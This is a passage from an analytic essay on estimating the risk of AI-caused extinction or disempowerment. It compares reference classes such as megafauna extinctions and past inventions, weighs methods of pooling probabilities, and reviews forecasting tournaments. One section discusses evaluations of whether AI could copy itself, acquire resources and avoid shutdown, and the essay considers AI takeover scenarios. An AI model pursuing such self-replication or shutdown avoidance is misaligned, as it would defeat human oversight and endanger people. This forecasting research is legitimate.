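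The highest extinction figure, 67%, comes from the species class. Without that class, the highest is 16.7%, from the record of two economic transitions.

Counting only disempowerment doesn't narrow the range, because the word covers very different losses. A weaver who takes a factory job, a colony that later regains its independence and a gorilla in a nature reserve have all lost some control, but few people would call all three outcomes catastrophic.

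Some disagreements about AI may therefore be smaller than they look. A person who puts the risk at 1% and a person who puts it at 90% could both be relying on colonial history, if the first means extinction and the second means loss of self-government.

### Changing one choice at a time

The remaining spread comes from three other choices: which cases to count, which prior to use and how to convert the result to a fifty-year risk. The next table shows the effect of changing each choice separately, and includes the outcome for comparison.

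| What changes | What stays fixed | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 111 countries, about 450 years | 0.45% (extinction) | 83% (colonisation) | 180 |
| Which newcomers count | Megafauna species lost, no time limit | 0.11% (all primates) | 50% (humans only) | 450 |
| Which victims count | Humans as the only newcomer | 15.9% (all mammal species, projected) | 67% (megafauna genera) | 4 |
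| What counts as one invention | Jeffreys prior, 50 years | 0.61% (each invention) | 5.0% (each category) | 8 |
| Prior | Nine harmless categories of invention | 0.83% (Haldane's 1932 rule) | 9.1% (Laplace's rule) | 11 |
| Conversion to 50 years | Megafauna genera lost to humans | 0.14% (ordinary years) | 67% (computation) | 480 |

The 0.14% in the last row is the risk to any one genus in a given fifty years, calculated as 1 − 0.33^(50/40,000), if 67% of genera disappeared at a constant rate over 40,000 years. The 67% comes from Freitas-Groff's conversion by computation.

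The choice of prior matters much more for the 81 separate inventions than for the fossil record. Laplace's rule gives a figure about 80 times Haldane's for the inventions, while the Jeffreys prior and Laplace's rule both give 67% for the fossil record, in which 101 of 150 genera were lost.

The choice of newcomers and the conversion to fifty years have much larger effects on the species figures. Averaging the loss of genera over all 72 primate genera and using ordinary years lowers the fifty-year risk to about 0.001%, which is below the average for asteroids, bioterrorism and the other known threats. The same fossils can therefore support nearly any figure from 0.001% to 67%, depending on whether AI would be more like a human or a typical primate and on how quickly it could act, and better fossil data would not settle either question.

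### Two ways to average

A forecaster who cannot choose between the figures might average them. The usual method is the arithmetic mean, the sum of the probabilities divided by their number. An alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. The forecaster converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back to a probability with *p* = odds / (1 + odds).

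Four of the extinction figures are 0.005% for known threats, 0.6% for inventions, 6.25% for megafauna averaged over the great apes, and 67% for megafauna genera after humans arrived. Their arithmetic mean is 18.5%. As odds, the figures are roughly 1 to 20,000, 1 to 166, 1 to 15 and 2 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is about 1 to 70, or 1.4%.

| | All four figures | Without the 67% | Without the 0.005% |
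|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18.5% | 2.3% | 24.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 0.27% | 8.5% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest figure, 67%, which contributes almost 17 of the 18.5 percentage points. The geometric mean would also fall without the 67%, but it is far more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to small figures. If the 0.005% were a hundred times smaller, the arithmetic mean would still be 18.5%, but the geometric mean would drop from 1.4% to 0.45%.

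These four figures leave out industrialization (16.7%) and colonial contact (0.45%). Including them changes the arithmetic mean to 15.2% and the geometric mean to 1.8%. The choice of averaging rule affects the pooled figure more than including these two classes does.

### Zeros and weights

If any figure is zero, the product of the odds is zero, and so is their geometric mean. Anyone using this rule therefore has to replace zeros first. Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next-smallest figure in the same set, a procedure called winsorising.

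The value used to replace a zero can change the geometric mean a great deal. If a fifth class gave a risk of exactly zero, the geometric mean would be 0.46% with a replacement value of 0.005%, and 0.21% with 0.0001%. The arithmetic mean needs no replacement and would be 14.8%.

Tiny figures cause nearly the same problem as zeros. Freitas-Groff lists sixteen yearly risks from known threats, including a collapse of the vacuum of space at 1 in 10^660. With equal weights, that one entry would lower the geometric mean by about forty orders of magnitude. His tables give the minimum for this class as zero, so he seems to have treated the entry as a zero and replaced it.

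A forecaster can give some figures more weight than others. To find a weighted arithmetic mean, the forecaster chooses weights that sum to one, multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results. A weighted geometric mean does the same with the logarithms of the odds. If the 67% counts twice as much as each of the other three figures in the example, the arithmetic mean rises from 18.5% to 28.2% and the geometric mean from 1.4% to 3.7%.

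Freitas-Groff starts from equal weights and reduces them for figures that largely repeat one another, such as two calculations from the same fossil count. He then adjusts the weights again where he finds the intuitive case for a class strong enough. This last step is a judgement about what AI resembles, the question the reference classes were supposed to help answer.

### The published totals

For extinction risk over fifty years, Freitas-Groff gets an average of 3.75% with the arithmetic mean and 0.032% with the geometric mean of odds. The first figure is more than a hundred times the second, although both use the same evidence.

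His tables make it possible to estimate the weights behind these averages. The arithmetic average for the species class is 5.05 percentage points higher over fifty years than over ten, and the overall average is 2.71 points higher. The averages for the other classes barely change, so the species class must have a little over half of the total weight. It therefore accounts for about 95% of the 3.75%.

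The class of known threats has a geometric mean of only 0.00037% and appears to have a little under 40% of the weight, which would explain the low overall geometric average. Leaving it out would raise that average to about 0.5% and the overall arithmetic average to about 6%. The two overall averages therefore mostly reflect two classes, one that raises the arithmetic average and another that lowers the geometric average.

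Freitas-Groff summarises the range for extinction as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The upper end matches his highest species figure for the first ten years, 16.5%, not the 67% he lists for fifty years. He thinks the megafauna figure may be a special case, but acknowledges that it probably involves the most intelligent species, which could make it the most relevant.

His range for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control is 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% and 26%. He was surprised that these figures were so much higher than the ones for extinction. They are higher partly because humans, governments and companies have all taken control of large amounts of resources, whereas nothing has yet caused human extinction.

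### Governments, AI incidents and product recalls

These totals also include three smaller classes. One is governments and companies, which Freitas-Groff includes because they combine many minds and so might already count as superhuman. For example, government spending equals 43.7% of US GDP, and governments employ 17.9% of workers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. His measures average about 40%, which he halves to allow for the possibility that AI would take over resources no faster than people do. This class has no extinction figure.

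Another class covers AI systems up to 2023, when he wrote. He fitted curves to deaths in a database of AI incidents and extended them to 8 billion deaths. Few of the recorded incidents had killed anyone, and none of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. Nine of his twelve yearly estimates are zero. He considers the class uninformative about extinction, but finds forecasts of how much work AI could automate more useful for estimating AI's share of the economy.

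The class of defective products has the widest range. At one end, manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production. At the other, the estimated chance of dying from recalled meat is about 2 in 10 billion. Most of this spread comes from the choice of outcome, since a recall for a faulty part is far more common than a death. The class average is 2.29%.

Some of the printed figures conflict. For AI incidents, the fifty-year geometric mean of 0.139% exceeds the stated maximum of 0.104%. The maximum appears to be the ten-year figure copied into the fifty-year table, and the correct value would be about 0.52%. The geometric mean is also nearly twice the arithmetic mean of 0.072%, because the nine zeros were replaced only for the geometric calculation.

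The figures for control of resources have similar problems. The average for AI's share of the economy is 30.5%, below the stated minimum of 34.3%. The overall geometric average of 25.8% is also hard to explain. The species class has a geometric mean of 0.014%, so equal weights would give an overall average of about 5%, and a larger weight on species would give less. The extinction totals are less affected, because AI incidents seem to have only about 3% of the weight.

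### Whether rival accounts can be averaged

The reference classes reflect incompatible ideas about what AI is. The extinction of the mammoths is very weak evidence about AI if AI is an ordinary technology that people operate, and the safety record of steam engines is no better if AI is more like a new species. Averaging the probabilities from the two classes may therefore produce a figure that neither side believes.

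There is still a good argument for the arithmetic mean here. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that the mean gives the right answer if one of several models is roughly correct and the forecaster doesn't know which. Each model's weight is then the probability that it is the correct one. Someone who gives the species comparison a 10% chance of being right, and accepts its 67% figure, must put the overall risk at 6.7% or more. An overall risk of 1.4% would imply that the species comparison has at most about a 2% chance of being right.

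The geometric mean does not fit this interpretation. The post shows this with an example that can be adapted to AI. Suppose there are three possible futures: extinction, survival without control, and survival with control. Each of three models assigns 50% to a different future and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each future 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%, although one of the three must happen. The results can be rescaled to total 100%, but the probability of extinction then depends on whether survival is split into two futures or treated as one.

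The case for geometric averaging is stronger when people have different evidence about the same thing. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg discuss two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin and watch different tosses. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. If they geometrically average their probabilities for the four possible sequences, they correctly become certain of heads followed by tails. The arithmetic mean gives that sequence only a one-in-three chance and leaves the other two-thirds on sequences that one of them has ruled out.

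If the two instead average their beliefs about the coin's bias, the geometric rule loses some information. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that when one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in another 100, the pooled belief is the same as if someone had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. The proportion of heads is right, but the belief is only as strong as 100 tosses would justify, although the two saw 200 between them.

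Cases from different reference classes can't simply be added up instead of averaging the classes' figures, because they are not like tosses of one coin. Combining 101 lost genera out of 150 with no extinctions from nine categories of invention would give 101 out of 159, or 64%. That would be a poor estimate of the risk from AI, because the fossil record would outweigh the inventions merely by containing more cases.

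Evidence from forecasting also supports the geometric rule. Critics commenting on *Average probabilities, not log odds* point to results from the forecasting site Metaculus, where averaging log odds consistently beat averaging probabilities. One commenter simulated experts who followed the same developing situation but stopped at different times. Averaging log odds worked better in this simulation because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had watched for longer.

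This advantage probably doesn't carry over to the reference classes. An expert who gives a very low probability may know something the others don't, but the 0.00037% figure for known threats is low mainly because large asteroids and nearby exploding stars are rare, which is not special knowledge about AI. The arithmetic mean is therefore easier to defend for rival accounts of AI, provided the weights represent how likely each account is to be right.

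### Combining first, then adjusting

The arithmetic argument assumes that exactly one model is roughly correct. That assumption can fail, because AI might resemble a technology in how people build and sell it and a new species in what it can do. Luke Muehlhauser, who has written about AI forecasting, proposed a looser procedure that he called model combination and adjustment. He chose "combination" over "averaging" because several imperfect models can together describe something better than any one of them.

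Muehlhauser's example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's recommendation and the diner's usual preference for Asian food are three separate outside views. The diner weights them by how well each tends to predict a good meal, and settles on a Thai restaurant. Then someone gives him a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. The three views didn't include this information, so he lowers his forecast of how much he will enjoy the meal. Muehlhauser also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", so that nobody mistakes one reference class for the only one.

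For AI, the adjustment could use a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable some evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Freitas-Groff recommends updating his figures this way. For example, evidence about AI systems that is three times more probable if they will cause extinction than if they won't would multiply the odds by three. That would raise Freitas-Groff's arithmetic average from 3.75% to about 10%, but his geometric average only from 0.032% to about 0.1%. Raising the geometric average to 3.75% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 120.

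The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone might give the species class a high weight because AI systems could pursue goals of their own, and then raise the average again for the same reason. In the restaurant example, the fruit was new information, but with AI, most of the facts a forecaster would use to adjust the average are also used to decide which classes belong in it.

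Freitas-Groff's final probabilities for both extinction and AI control of resources were higher than his pooled figures. The exercise still made him less worried about extinction itself, but more convinced that AI was important.

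## How forecasters have chosen among the classes

Freitas-Groff chose the weights for his reference classes himself, and someone else could weight the same classes very differently. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that includes Philip Tetlock, has twice asked groups of people for their probability of AI catastrophe and their reasoning. FRI's Ezra Karger explained why in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *#200*. He said that people who debate AI risk policy assume the risk is large enough to matter, but that it is very hard to find anyone stating the belief they start from.

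### The 2022 tournament

FRI's first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The other 89 were experts, including AI researchers, biologists and people who study threats to humanity in general. Participants forecast dozens of events, discussed them in teams, revised their answers and wrote down their reasons.

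FRI would have had to wait decades to reward accurate forecasts about 2100, so for years after 2030 it used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best earned the most. FRI also gave prizes for good written arguments.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what other forecasters think, which isn't the same as knowing about AI. Participants who scored well tended to give lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. But superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts.

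The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. The AI rows in the table compare superforecasters only with the AI experts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
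| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Dividing the last row by the one above it shows roughly how likely each group thought an AI catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. The result is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These are similar, so the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity.

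Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views through discussion over four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

The figures should be treated with caution, partly because the experts were not a random sample. 42% of them had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The way a question is asked can also greatly affect estimates of small probabilities. In FRI's survey of the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when people saw different example probabilities or answered in odds instead of percentages. Professional forecasters are probably less swayed by this, but they also saw a list of earlier estimates of AI risk,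 several of which were 5%.

### What the participants used as a record

Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts when they could extrapolate from past data, as with global warming or the number of health emergencies the World Health Organization would declare. They disagreed most about events that had never happened, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus or an AI catastrophe.

Several teams nevertheless appealed to base rates to explain their AI forecasts. One argued that killing nearly everyone would be so difficult that the probability was very low even on the most generous reading of the base rate. That base rate is a count of zero, so the physical evidence matters more. Another team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and roughly ten thousand people belong to tribes with no outside contact, while the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000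 survivors.

Other participants treated AI as one of a series of overhyped technologies. They recalled earlier predictions of human-level AI that had not come true, and pointed out that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts expected. These reference classes of technology forecasts give reason to doubt predictions of when powerful AI will arrive, but provide much less information about what it would do. Participants who expected faster progress extrapolated the growth in computing power over the previous 78 years to the next 78.

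One team drew reassurance even from the comparison with animals, writing that an AI system would have no reason to exterminate the world's raccoons, which are no threat to it, and that the same would be true of people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea. But the future of raccoons, like that of Bostrom's gorillas, depends largely on people, so this argument is little comfort to anyone who fears disempowerment.

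Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but only about a tenth as likely to cause extinction. This fits Freitas-Groff's argument that known threats understate the risk from AI because AI, unlike a bomb, could seek out survivors.

A survey after the tournament tested how much of the disagreement came from doubts about AI progress. It asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could replace human labour completely, or would transform the economy as much as if they could.

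| Extinction risk, among those who answered the survey | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 2% | 0.225% |
| By 2100, assuming such AI by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
| By 2200, assuming such AI by 2070 | 7% | 3% |

The assumption more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate, but it was still a sixth of the experts'. Extending the forecast by another century narrowed the gap further, because the superforecasters' estimate tripled while the experts' barely changed. The groups therefore disagreed about both whether such AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be soon afterwards.

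### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

Readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the arguments for AI risk, or that the experts had never heard good arguments against it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller project that FRI ran in April and May 2023 to test this. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on evidence that would change their minds.

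FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because FRI chose participants who disagreed, the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

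The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and questioned researchers from DeepMind and elsewhere.

Rosenberg and colleagues' main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted human extinction, and also a collapse that began before 2100 and kept either the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition is much stricter than the one in earlier sections. It excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control but lets billions of people live comfortably.

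| | Sceptics at the start | Sceptics at the end | Concerned at the start | Concerned at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower probability than the least worried member of the other group. Pooling the two final medians doesn't give a natural compromise either, since their arithmetic mean is about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%.

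Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three explained that politicians and the public had taken AI risk more seriously than expected since the release of the language model GPT-4 that spring. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of catastrophe. Only one cited a base rate, having learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared.

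Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the two groups produced very similar lists. The gap also wasn't mainly about whether a few people in remote places would survive. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%.

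### Two different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to broader assumptions about the world. The sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived.

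Their forecasts roughly fit those records. The sceptics' 0.12% lies between the average for known extinction threats (0.0054%) and the lowest estimate for inventions (0.61%). The concerned group's 20% lies between the loss of megafauna averaged over the great apes (6.25%) and the loss after humans arrived (50%). The match is loose because those figures cover different periods and the participants described their starting points rather than a calculation from fossil or patent data.

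The sceptics used the record of slow change mostly to estimate individual steps between today's AI and human extinction. They mentioned how long people take to adopt new products, how old technologies persist, and how self-driving cars had mastered most of driving but still struggled with the rest. One sceptic compared the fear of AI to the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Each comparison is a reason to expect a delay or an obstacle at one of those steps.

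The concerned participants were less comfortable with base rates, at least in this form. One thought them unhelpful if AI could make the economy grow by 15% a year. Another distrusted anyone who started from an extreme probability, because different reference classes give different starting points. That objection is stronger against a starting probability of 0.0001% than against one of 20%, but it also applies to treating megafauna extinctions as the only relevant reference class.

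A starting point also determines which outcome seems to need an explanation. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and a concerned participant replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five safeguards, such as well-chosen goals, good testing and competent regulation, and each has an independent 25% chance of failing. If a catastrophe requires all five to fail, its probability is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which matches the sceptics' initial estimate. If a single failure is enough, it is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Two people could therefore agree about every safeguard and still differ this widely, because they disagree about how many must fail.

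The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in practice. The sceptics' preference could itself rest on a reference class. One concerned participant summarised their case by writing that long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts are often wrong. But arguments for safety can also be long chains, and a record of mistaken theories doesn't show whether the next one will overstate or understate the risk.

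### Seventy-seven years or a thousand

Despite their different headline figures, both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Such a displacement would put people close to the position of Bostrom's gorillas, so most of the sceptics accepted that this comparison would eventually apply. Some participants did not think the displacement would necessarily be bad.

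The sceptics expected such a long delay after AI had mastered most mental work because a minority of important tasks might still need people, robots might lag behind software, and companies might run out of useful training data. They also gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would be developed but not widely used by 2100, because it was too expensive or people decided against it. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly use the history of electricity to argue that deployment will be slow.

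At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes that AI systems, or people misusing them, might cause over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| Period in which at least one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
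| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Each row is a separate median, so the first three don't add up exactly to the last. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* highlights the thousand-year result as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe.

Two changes produce this narrower gap. On the strict definition, the concerned group's median is about 170 times the sceptics'. Broadening the outcome while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio to about 4.6 but increases the difference from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduces the ratio to 1.3 and the difference to 10 points.

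The broader outcome also includes harms that have little to do with a more capable species. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in well-being before 2100, twice the concerned group's 2%. That is about half of the sceptics' 7.6%. Much of their worry about this century was therefore about what people would do to one another with a powerful technology. The history of industrialization or conquest may be a better guide to that than the fossil record.

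A belief in slow change can't fully explain the sceptics' low estimates. They gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group gave 43%, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. But when the sceptics assumed that such growth would happen, their median for existential catastrophe rose only to 0.5%, while the concerned group's was 26%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, and eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, in some cases because it would show that people had learned to control very capable systems.

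### The test both groups took seriously

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 events that might settle part of the dispute by 2030. They made forecasts on the best of these and stated how each would change their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe. The most promising concerned METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals.

The question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off when operating outside a controlled environment. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

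The next table shows how this and several other events would affect each group's estimate. The organisers used the participants' other answers to calculate what each estimate would be if an event didn't happen.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Sceptics if it happens | Sceptics if not | Concerned if it happens | Concerned if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find all three abilities | 1.0% | 0.10% | 25% | 22.8% |
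| World growth above 15% in a year, by 2070 | 0.50% | 0.10% | 26% | 19.8% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 23.8% |
| AI passes a set milestone in coding | 0.12% | 0.12% | 25% | 16% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 0.20% | 0.12% | 40% | 18.9% |
| Median superforecaster reaches 5% for AI extinction | 1.0% | 0.02% | 28% | 16.7% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 0.10% | 0.10% | 6% | 32.4% |

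A positive finding by evaluators would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10. Reaching the concerned group's 20% would require a ratio of about 250. The sceptics would still think catastrophe unlikely even after the worst possible result on this test.

The test would reduce the disagreement mainly if evaluators did not find these abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with one pair of participants. The sceptic gave existential catastrophe a 0.2% chance and would barely change that forecast after either result. The concerned participant gave it 22.9%, which would rise to 30.5% after a positive finding and fall to 19.4% without one. Their present gap of 22.7 percentage points would therefore grow to about 30 or shrink to about 19. Pooling their forecasts gives a 22% chance of a positive finding. By FRI's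 calculation, the expected gap is then 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than the present one (the rounded figures given here imply 21.7).

Some participants interpreted a positive finding differently. One sceptic doubted that it would mean much, because a system might only barely have all three abilities, and the discovery would prompt people to build better safeguards. A few concerned participants thought it might be reassuring, since it would show that evaluators could detect such abilities in time. Others thought the benefit of the warning might offset the harm of having less time to prepare.

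Incidents outside formal evaluations are harder to interpret. An AI system that broke out of a test environment or attacked another company's computers would show part of what the sceptics doubted, but not that it could pay for its own computing power or survive a determined attempt to shut it down. The question also required evaluators to reach a conclusion about all three abilities together. A sceptic could reasonably raise an estimate after such an incident, but the tenfold increase in the table was for all three abilities.

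Estimates for such unfamiliar events can also be unstable. FRI asked participants two versions of a question about how their estimates would change if AI caused two disasters, the second deadlier than the first. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe rose to 37% in the version that took about ten minutes and fell to 17% in the version that took about an hour. The wording may account for some of the difference, but the reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on any one row of the table.

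The last two rows are about people changing their minds. Among the events that FRI could check by 2030, the most informative for each group was a change of mind by people it already trusted. The median sceptic would not respond at all if well-known safety researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people expect someone whose judgement they trust to have a good reason for changing it, but they can't rule out that people simply defer to those they trust. Either way, a forecaster's choice of reference class may partly depend on whose reasoning already seemed sound to them.

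### Errors about progress and errors about catastrophe

Some of the tournament's forecasts underestimated AI progress. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while the experts expected $65 million. A leaked estimate put the cost of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about $63 million.

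You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up showed both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, and that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. This account is second-hand, but the olympiad forecasts are consistent with it.

These errors count against using the slow-change record to predict what AI will be able to do. They bear much less directly on the probability of catastrophe, because a person can expect rapid progress and still think extinction very improbable. In the 2023 project, the sceptics' estimates hardly depended on whether AI reached the milestones in mathematics and coding. The sceptics had also thought both milestones more likely than the concerned group did, at 20% against 10% for mathematics and 70% against 65% for coding.

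The survey after the tournament gives a rough limit on how much correcting for faster progress would change the superforecasters' estimates. Their answers imply that if they were certain AI able to replace all human labour would exist by 2070, they would put the risk of extinction by 2100 at about 1%. To reach the experts' 6%, they would also have to change their minds about what such AI would do.

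The correction may need to be larger. If superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities because they habitually expect slow change, they may also have underestimated how quickly companies and governments would hand work over to it, which would make their conditional estimates too low as well. But a model can improve at mathematics without any institution changing, whereas replacing workers or controlling an army requires many people to cooperate. Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities could therefore still be right about how quickly it will be deployed. Checking whether the record of slow deployment holds for AI requires data on its deployment, not just its abilities.

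The experts' better forecasts don't confirm the comparison with the megafauna either, because that comparison is about what happens once a much more capable newcomer exists. Faster progress would bring that moment closer, but it wouldn't show whether people would die out like mammoths or survive like raccoons. The experts' forecasts were also only relatively better, since they expected AI to take longer to win at the olympiad than it did.

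People have also reacted to the same news in opposite ways. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of a global catastrophe from AI rose from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the spring of 2023, the concerned group in FRI's project lowered its median from 25% to 20%. Its members already expected powerful AI, but several were surprised that governments had begun to respond.

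## Whether so wide a range constrains an estimate

Depending on the reference class, the estimated chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years ranges from about 0.001% to 67%. A range that wide could still constrain what a reasonable person believes. It might fix a single probability, rule out some probabilities, or determine how much more evidence a person needs before settling on one.

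The range doesn't determine a single estimate. Freitas-Groff's two ways of averaging gave 3.75% and 0.032%, and months of discussion did not bring forecasters to agreement. Whether the range rules out any estimates depends on what can be inferred from a reference class, which is disputed. Its effect on how much further evidence is needed is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

### How much evidence a change of mind takes

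New evidence multiplies a person's odds by its likelihood ratio. Freitas-Groff's summary range for extinction runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, or odds of 1 to 9,999 and 1 to 5. Moving from the bottom to the top takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9,999 / 5, or about 2,000. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, moving from the sceptics' final 0.12% (odds of about 1 to 832) to the concerned group's 20% (1 to 4) takes a ratio of 208.

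A single observation is rarely 2,000 times as probable if extinction is coming as if it is not. Reaching that ratio takes about eleven independent observations, each twice as probable if extinction is coming. The median sceptic in the 2023 project thought the most alarming test result considered would multiply the odds by about ten. Two independent results of that strength would raise an estimate of 0.12% to 11%, and a third would raise it to 55%.

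The table gives the ratio needed to get from several starting points to several conclusions. A fraction such as 1/20 means the evidence must be twenty times more probable if AI will *not* cause extinction than if it will.

| Starting point | To reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (bottom of the summary range) | 101 | 1,111 | 9,999 | about 90,000 |
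| 3.75% (arithmetic average) | 1/3.9 | 2.9 | 26 | 231 |
| 16.7% (top of the summary range) | 1/20 | 1/1.8 | 5 | 45 |
| 67% (megafauna genera) | 1/201 | 1/18 | 1/2 | 4.4 |

Someone confident that the risk is high or low therefore needs strong evidence if they start from a reference class at the other end of the range. Someone who starts from the megafauna and concludes that the risk is 1% needs evidence about 200 times more probable if AI is harmless than if it is catastrophic. But the arithmetic doesn't determine which reference class to start from. Someone who wants to end at 20% can start from the great-ape average of 6.25%, and then needs evidence only 3.75 times more probable if AI is catastrophic than if it is harmless.

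Evidence also won't bring estimates closer together if people agree about its strength. If everyone applies a likelihood ratio of ten, the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range rises from 0.01% to 0.1% and the top from 16.7% to 67%, but the odds at the two ends still differ by a factor of 2,000. Evidence narrows the range only if it bears on which comparison fits AI, so that it moves people at one end more than people at the other.

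### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky doubts that people can choose among these comparisons without deciding the answer in advance. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he describes a game of "reference class tennis" between people who each have a favourite class. The LessWrong user taw had compared the idea of self-improving AI to earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that none of those had come true. The economist Robin Hanson had compared self-improving AI to four earlier jumps in growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He extrapolated that the economy would double every week or two after the next jump.

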